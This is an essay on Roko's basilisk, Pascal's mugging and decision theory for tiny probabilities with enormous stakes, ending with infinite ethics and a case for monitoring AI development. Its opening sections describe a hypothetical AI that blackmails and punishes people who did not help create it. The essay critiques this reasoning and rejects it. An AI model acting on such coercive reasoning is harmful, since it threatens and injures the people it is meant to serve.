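In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on the forum LessWrong about a future AI that would punish people for not having helped to create it. People now call the argument Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the AI would supposedly target those who had heard of it. Its premises are roughly these:

1. An intelligence explosion will go well and produce a powerful AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection.
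2. This AI would prefer that people in the past had done more to prevent catastrophes and so to bring it about (auxiliary).
3. Its reasoning allows it to carry out threats that people predicted before it existed (auxiliary).
4. People today can predict its behaviour well enough for such a threat to affect them (auxiliary).
5. The gain from their extra help would outweigh the cost of punishing those who refuse (auxiliary).
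6. So the AI would punish people who knew of the danger and did not give all their spare income to reduce it.

Many readers of the forum took powerful AI seriously and were interested in decision theories on which agents can cooperate without influencing each other, but they generally rejected the conclusion. Once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them would use up resources without changing what they did.

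This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, but Roko was assuming a different theory, proposed by Yudkowsky. The page on LessWrong explains how a threat could work under such a theory. In its example, Alice has read the complete program of Bob, an AI that somebody will run in the future. She can see that Bob will do things she dislikes unless she leaves it a large sum of money. Because she can predict this, Bob's future behaviour gives her a reason to pay now.

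Nobody is in Alice's position, so premise 4 fails even if Roko was right about decision theory. Suppose that the AI loses 1 unit of whatever it values by punishing a person, and that the person's help would have been worth 10. A policy of carrying out threats is then worthwhile only if it makes the person at least 10 percentage points more likely to help. But people who can't tell an AI with this policy from one that would let them worry and never punish them will respond to both in the same way, so the increase is zero and the AI only loses by punishing them. Unlike in Oesterheld's argument, adding more people doesn't make up for a weak connection between decisions, because the AI would lose another unit for each person it punished.

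Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that an AI that wanted to blackmail people would do best if they believed the threat and the AI never had to carry it out. He thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to rule out such a bluff, even if they tried. He also argued that a well-designed agent would ignore blackmail while still accepting trades that benefit both sides, so a blackmailer would have no reason to threaten it. He denied that an AI guided by human values would torture anyone, and so thought that the AI in premise 1 would not behave as Roko described.

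The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* says that the forum's members believed all of the argument's premises but not necessarily its conclusion. That position is consistent, because the premises in the post don't entail the conclusion. They concern superintelligent AI, decision theory and the idea that a simulated copy of you is you. They don't include the claim that anyone can check whether the AI would keep its word, so a person could believe them all and still expect no punishment.

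*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko argued people should never build an AI of this kind, because it would punish them if they did. He reasoned backwards from an unacceptable consequence, as Moore did with Hume's principles. Since the punishment doesn't follow from building the AI, his reason for not building it fails too, though there may be better ones. Many later accounts wrongly say that he used the argument to raise money for building such an AI.

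## How should an improbable premise with large stakes affect what one does?

Someone can disbelieve a premise and still have good reason to act on it. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how probable the premise is, how bad the loss would be, how much the precaution would help, and what one would have to give up to take it.

The standard way to combine probability and stakes is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a precaution takes 1 unit of resources and, if the premise is true, has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 units. At a credence of 0.05 in the premise, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 5 units, so the precaution is worth taking even though it has a 99.5% chance of achieving nothing. It breaks even at a credence of 0.01, so a person who is 98% sure that the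 premise is false should take it, but a person who is 99.5% sure should not.

This assumes that the precaution does no harm if the premise is false. If it did a further 5 units of harm in that case, the expected harm would be 0.95 × 5, or 4.75 units, and the precaution would no longer be worthwhile.

At a credence of one in a million, the loss would have to exceed 10 million units to justify the same precaution. Claims about the whole future of humanity can involve losses that large. But hardly anyone can tell whether their credence in a strange claim should be one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the loss needed to justify the precaution is a thousand times larger.

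### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger says that our world is a simulation and demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Adding another arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and the number in the threat is far larger than that.

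The example is a problem for the universal prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. Changing 3↑3 to 3↑↑3 adds one character, or eight bits. This divides the probability by about 256 but multiplies the number of lives by more than 280 billion. A program for a world with such magic powers would be much longer than the English sentence stating the threat, which makes the threat extremely improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset the number of lives.

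Most people would laugh at the stranger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate probabilities and values this way would take the stranger seriously, and that tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal hands over his wallet because the offer's expected value is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one.

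Pascal states his credence before he hears how large the promise is. He was more careful earlier, when he thought the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If his credence fell tenfold whenever the offer rose tenfold, a larger offer would be no more attractive than a smaller one. But a credence based on the length of a description can't fall that fast, because "1,000 quadrillion" is hardly longer than "10 quadrillion".

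A common reply is that the stranger might instead kill the people only if he gets the money. Similar reasoning works quite well against Pascal's original argument, since for every god who rewards believers we can imagine another who rewards atheists. With finite stakes, however, the reply works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to save the people than to kill them, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else.

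*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This makes sense, because an estimate that supports giving money to a mugger is probably mistaken. But a fixed allowance for error isn't enough on its own. If Pascal decides that his estimate has only a one in a thousand chance of being right, the mugger can promise a thousand times as much.

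Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that take a lot of computation, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does. Simulating n people takes at least n steps, so under the speed prior the probability of the threat falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises. Yudkowsky called this a hack that solves the problem, but doubted that it was true. He asked whether the same reasoning should make us believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop would take less space to compute.

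### The devil's tickets

The difficulty doesn't depend on muggers or any particular prior. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. The person makes 50,000 swaps, is left with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, and dies that night.

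Every swap seems to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems worse than the first. Any theory has to respond in one of three ways:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. However good a certain benefit is, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more.
- A *timid* theory rejects at least one of the swaps. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
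- A *non-transitive* theory can accept both judgments, because it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas largely set aside the third option, although they think their paradox could reasonably make people more sympathetic to it. Its obvious drawback is that a person who prefers each new ticket to the one before it, but the first ticket to the final one, has no stable favourite.

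### Accepting the long shot

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. His paper *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) compares two ways of giving away $2,000. One is to buy bed nets that are certain to save a person from malaria. The other is to fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits his intuition favours the bed nets, but he argues the research is the better choice.

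He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This weakens the case against fanaticism but doesn't show that fanaticism is right, since people who confuse these probabilities might also be too willing to bet on a tiny chance of success. He argues for fanaticism by pointing to the drawbacks of the alternatives.

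But recklessness also has problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on for ever. Each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any result it could have, and a player who wins 1,024 units should want to swap them for another turn, even though that turn has a 3/4 chance of yielding 4 or less. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory has to accept this kind of conclusion or give up an even more plausible principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

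The speed prior blocks Pascal's mugging, but expected values can still be infinite. Suppose a universe adds people at a steady rate as it runs, and each doubling of its computing time halves its chance of getting that far. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the expected number of people, as each prize does to the expected winnings in the St Petersburg gamble, so the total is infinite.

Reckless theories also lead to an obsession with infinity. If some finite prize would justify taking a one in a trillion chance, an infinite prize would justify taking any chance, however small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia but are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would devote almost all their resources to looking for it as long as they had any doubt. In practice the obsession might affect behaviour less than it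 seems to, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes is also most likely to find infinite value if it exists.

### Ignoring small chances or limiting value

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose ignoring outcomes whose probabilities are small enough. In the simplest version, a person sets a threshold, say one in 100,000, and treats anything less likely as impossible, so Pascal would not give the mugger his wallet. Wilkinson points out that Smith's proposal can be read in two ways, and that the reading Smith prefers does not rule out fanaticism.

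One difficulty with ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below it. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties.

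Even the repaired version gives strange results near the threshold. On this view, creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives with a probability just below the threshold is never better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. A threshold also doesn't rule out all long shots. A person whose threshold is 0.00001 may still have to give up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

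The other timid approach limits utility, so that beyond some point more lives or more years add almost nothing. Suppose saving any number of people is never worth more than saving 10 billion people is today. At Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion, preventing the mugger's threat would be worth at most a millionth of a life. Five dollars would do far more good than that if $2,000 saves a life, as in Wilkinson's example.

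A limit on total value makes our decisions depend on what exists in places we can never affect. Ending extreme poverty on Earth would achieve almost nothing if wonderful civilisations in distant galaxies had already brought the total close to the limit, but a great deal if those galaxies were empty. That seems wrong, since the poor would benefit equally in both cases.

Limits can also encourage long shots. In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, the people of a utopia believe their history was as happy as their present, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so even helping everyone alive would add very little. If the conspiracy theory is true, the world is far from the limit, and helping a few people would add much more. Their best policy may therefore be one that helps only a few people, and only if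 the conspiracy theory is true.

A further example counts against timid theories in general. One plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A revised plan is just as likely to succeed and usually saves 10,000 when it does, but in one success out of a hundred it saves only 999. The revision seems clearly better. After a thousand such revisions, each multiplying the usual number by ten and lowering the other by one, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people, and the other 0.1% of the original 10% is now a chance of saving nobody. A theory that is timid about cases like this one implies that the final plan is no better than the first, so it must reject at least one of these apparent improvements.

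People who are unsure which theory is right may still act recklessly. If they treat that uncertainty like any other and maximise expected utility, even a small credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to the view that value has no limit will give in to a mugger who promises a hundred times what would persuade someone certain of that view. People could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most probable, but they would then have to ignore every other theory they take seriously.

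I find it more plausible that utility is limited for the years of one person's life than for the number of people saved. I don't find any general answer to the paradox convincing, but many decisions don't depend on having one.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Informed people do not report tiny credences in an intelligence explosion. Just over half of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked about the argument for one put its chance of being broadly correct above 40%, and even Chalmers's hypothetical 1% is a thousand times the threshold of one in 100,000. Someone who ignores very small probabilities therefore has no reason to ignore this one. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to the habit of calling every argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging.

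Even if a danger is likely, the probability that a particular act makes a difference can be tiny. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that everyday actions will affect humanity's long-term future. If buying the pint had one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of saving 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, it would save 10 billion lives in expectation. Someone can refuse the stranger and still support a law that has a 10% chance of averting a disaster.

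Monitoring can be worthwhile for people who disagree sharply about how likely an explosion is. Suppose limits on AI development would cost 100 units and have a 50% chance of averting a loss of 1,000 if an explosion is coming, but would achieve nothing otherwise. Reliable monitoring that costs 1 unit and reveals in time whether an explosion is coming would let governments impose the limits only if they were needed.

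| Credence in an explosion | Impose limits now | Do nothing | Monitor, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −75 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 0 | 199 |

The figures are expected gains after costs. The sceptic would reject limits today and the believer would impose them, but both do best by monitoring first. The sceptic sees a 95% chance that monitoring will find no explosion, and monitoring could save the believer 100 units of unnecessary cost. This result supports the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose, provided that companies report honestly and the warning comes early enough. If an explosion could begin and do its damage before anyone read the reports, the believer would do better to impose limits now.

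### Acting in an infinite world

In a computable multiverse, the stakes may be the same whatever anyone does. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom pointed out that a finite act can't change an infinite total. If infinitely many people have one unit of happiness each, giving one of them a second unit leaves the total infinite. If there is infinite suffering as well, the total has no definite value. In either case, a theory that ranks acts only by the total value of the world gives no reason to prefer saving a life to ending one. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, observe that this threatens the case for giving priority to the long-term future, because that case depends on how much value the future could contain.

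Even someone who thinks a world with infinite positive value is very unlikely can't use expected value to rank acts. If they give such a world a one in a million chance, every act has the same infinite expected total, because one millionth of infinity is still infinity. A single infinite space with our own laws of physics would have this effect even without the computable multiverse.

We could instead compare two acts only by what they change. Saving a life would then count as one more life, whatever exists elsewhere. This works for an act with finitely many effects. But Oesterheld argues that our choices are linked to those of similar agents. If so, each choice may be linked to infinitely many others, and the comparison would need a way to add up infinitely many differences.

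A measure might provide one. Suppose that each universe contains between −100 and 100 units of value and that the universes' weights add up to 1. The weighted total then also lies between −100 and 100. In a universe with a weight of 2<sup>−200</sup>, an act that adds 1 unit raises the total by 2<sup>−200</sup>, and one that adds 2 units raises it by twice as much. These amounts are tiny, but both acts have the same weight, so the second is better, as it would be if ours were the only universe.

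The weights would have to determine both what we should expect and how much people matter, and a measure suited to the first purpose may not suit the second. It is hard to see why a person's suffering should count for less because their universe takes a longer program to generate. The choice of programming language affects the weights, so it could also affect whom we should help.

Weighting universes isn't enough if a single universe can contain infinite value. One could also weight the people within it by the number of bits it takes to find each of them, as in Hutter's method, with more bits meaning less weight. This would stop the mugger, because however many victims he simulated, their weights would add up to no more than the weight of their universe. But finding one person among about a thousand takes 10 bits, and finding one among about a million takes 20, so each person in the larger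 population would get about a thousandth of the weight of each person in the smaller one. Saving a million people in one universe would then count for no more than saving a thousand in another with the same weight, which most people would find hard to accept.

Even these weights can fail. *On infinite ethics* considers a world in which people's happiness rises as fast as their weights fall. Each person then adds 1 to the weighted total, which becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without end. If everyone became a million times happier, the total would still be infinite, so the calculation would show no improvement. A limit on how much value one life can contain would prevent this. But anyone who accepts such a limit must refuse one of the devil's swaps, because at some point ten times as many happy years would not be worth a 0.1% fall in the chance of living them.
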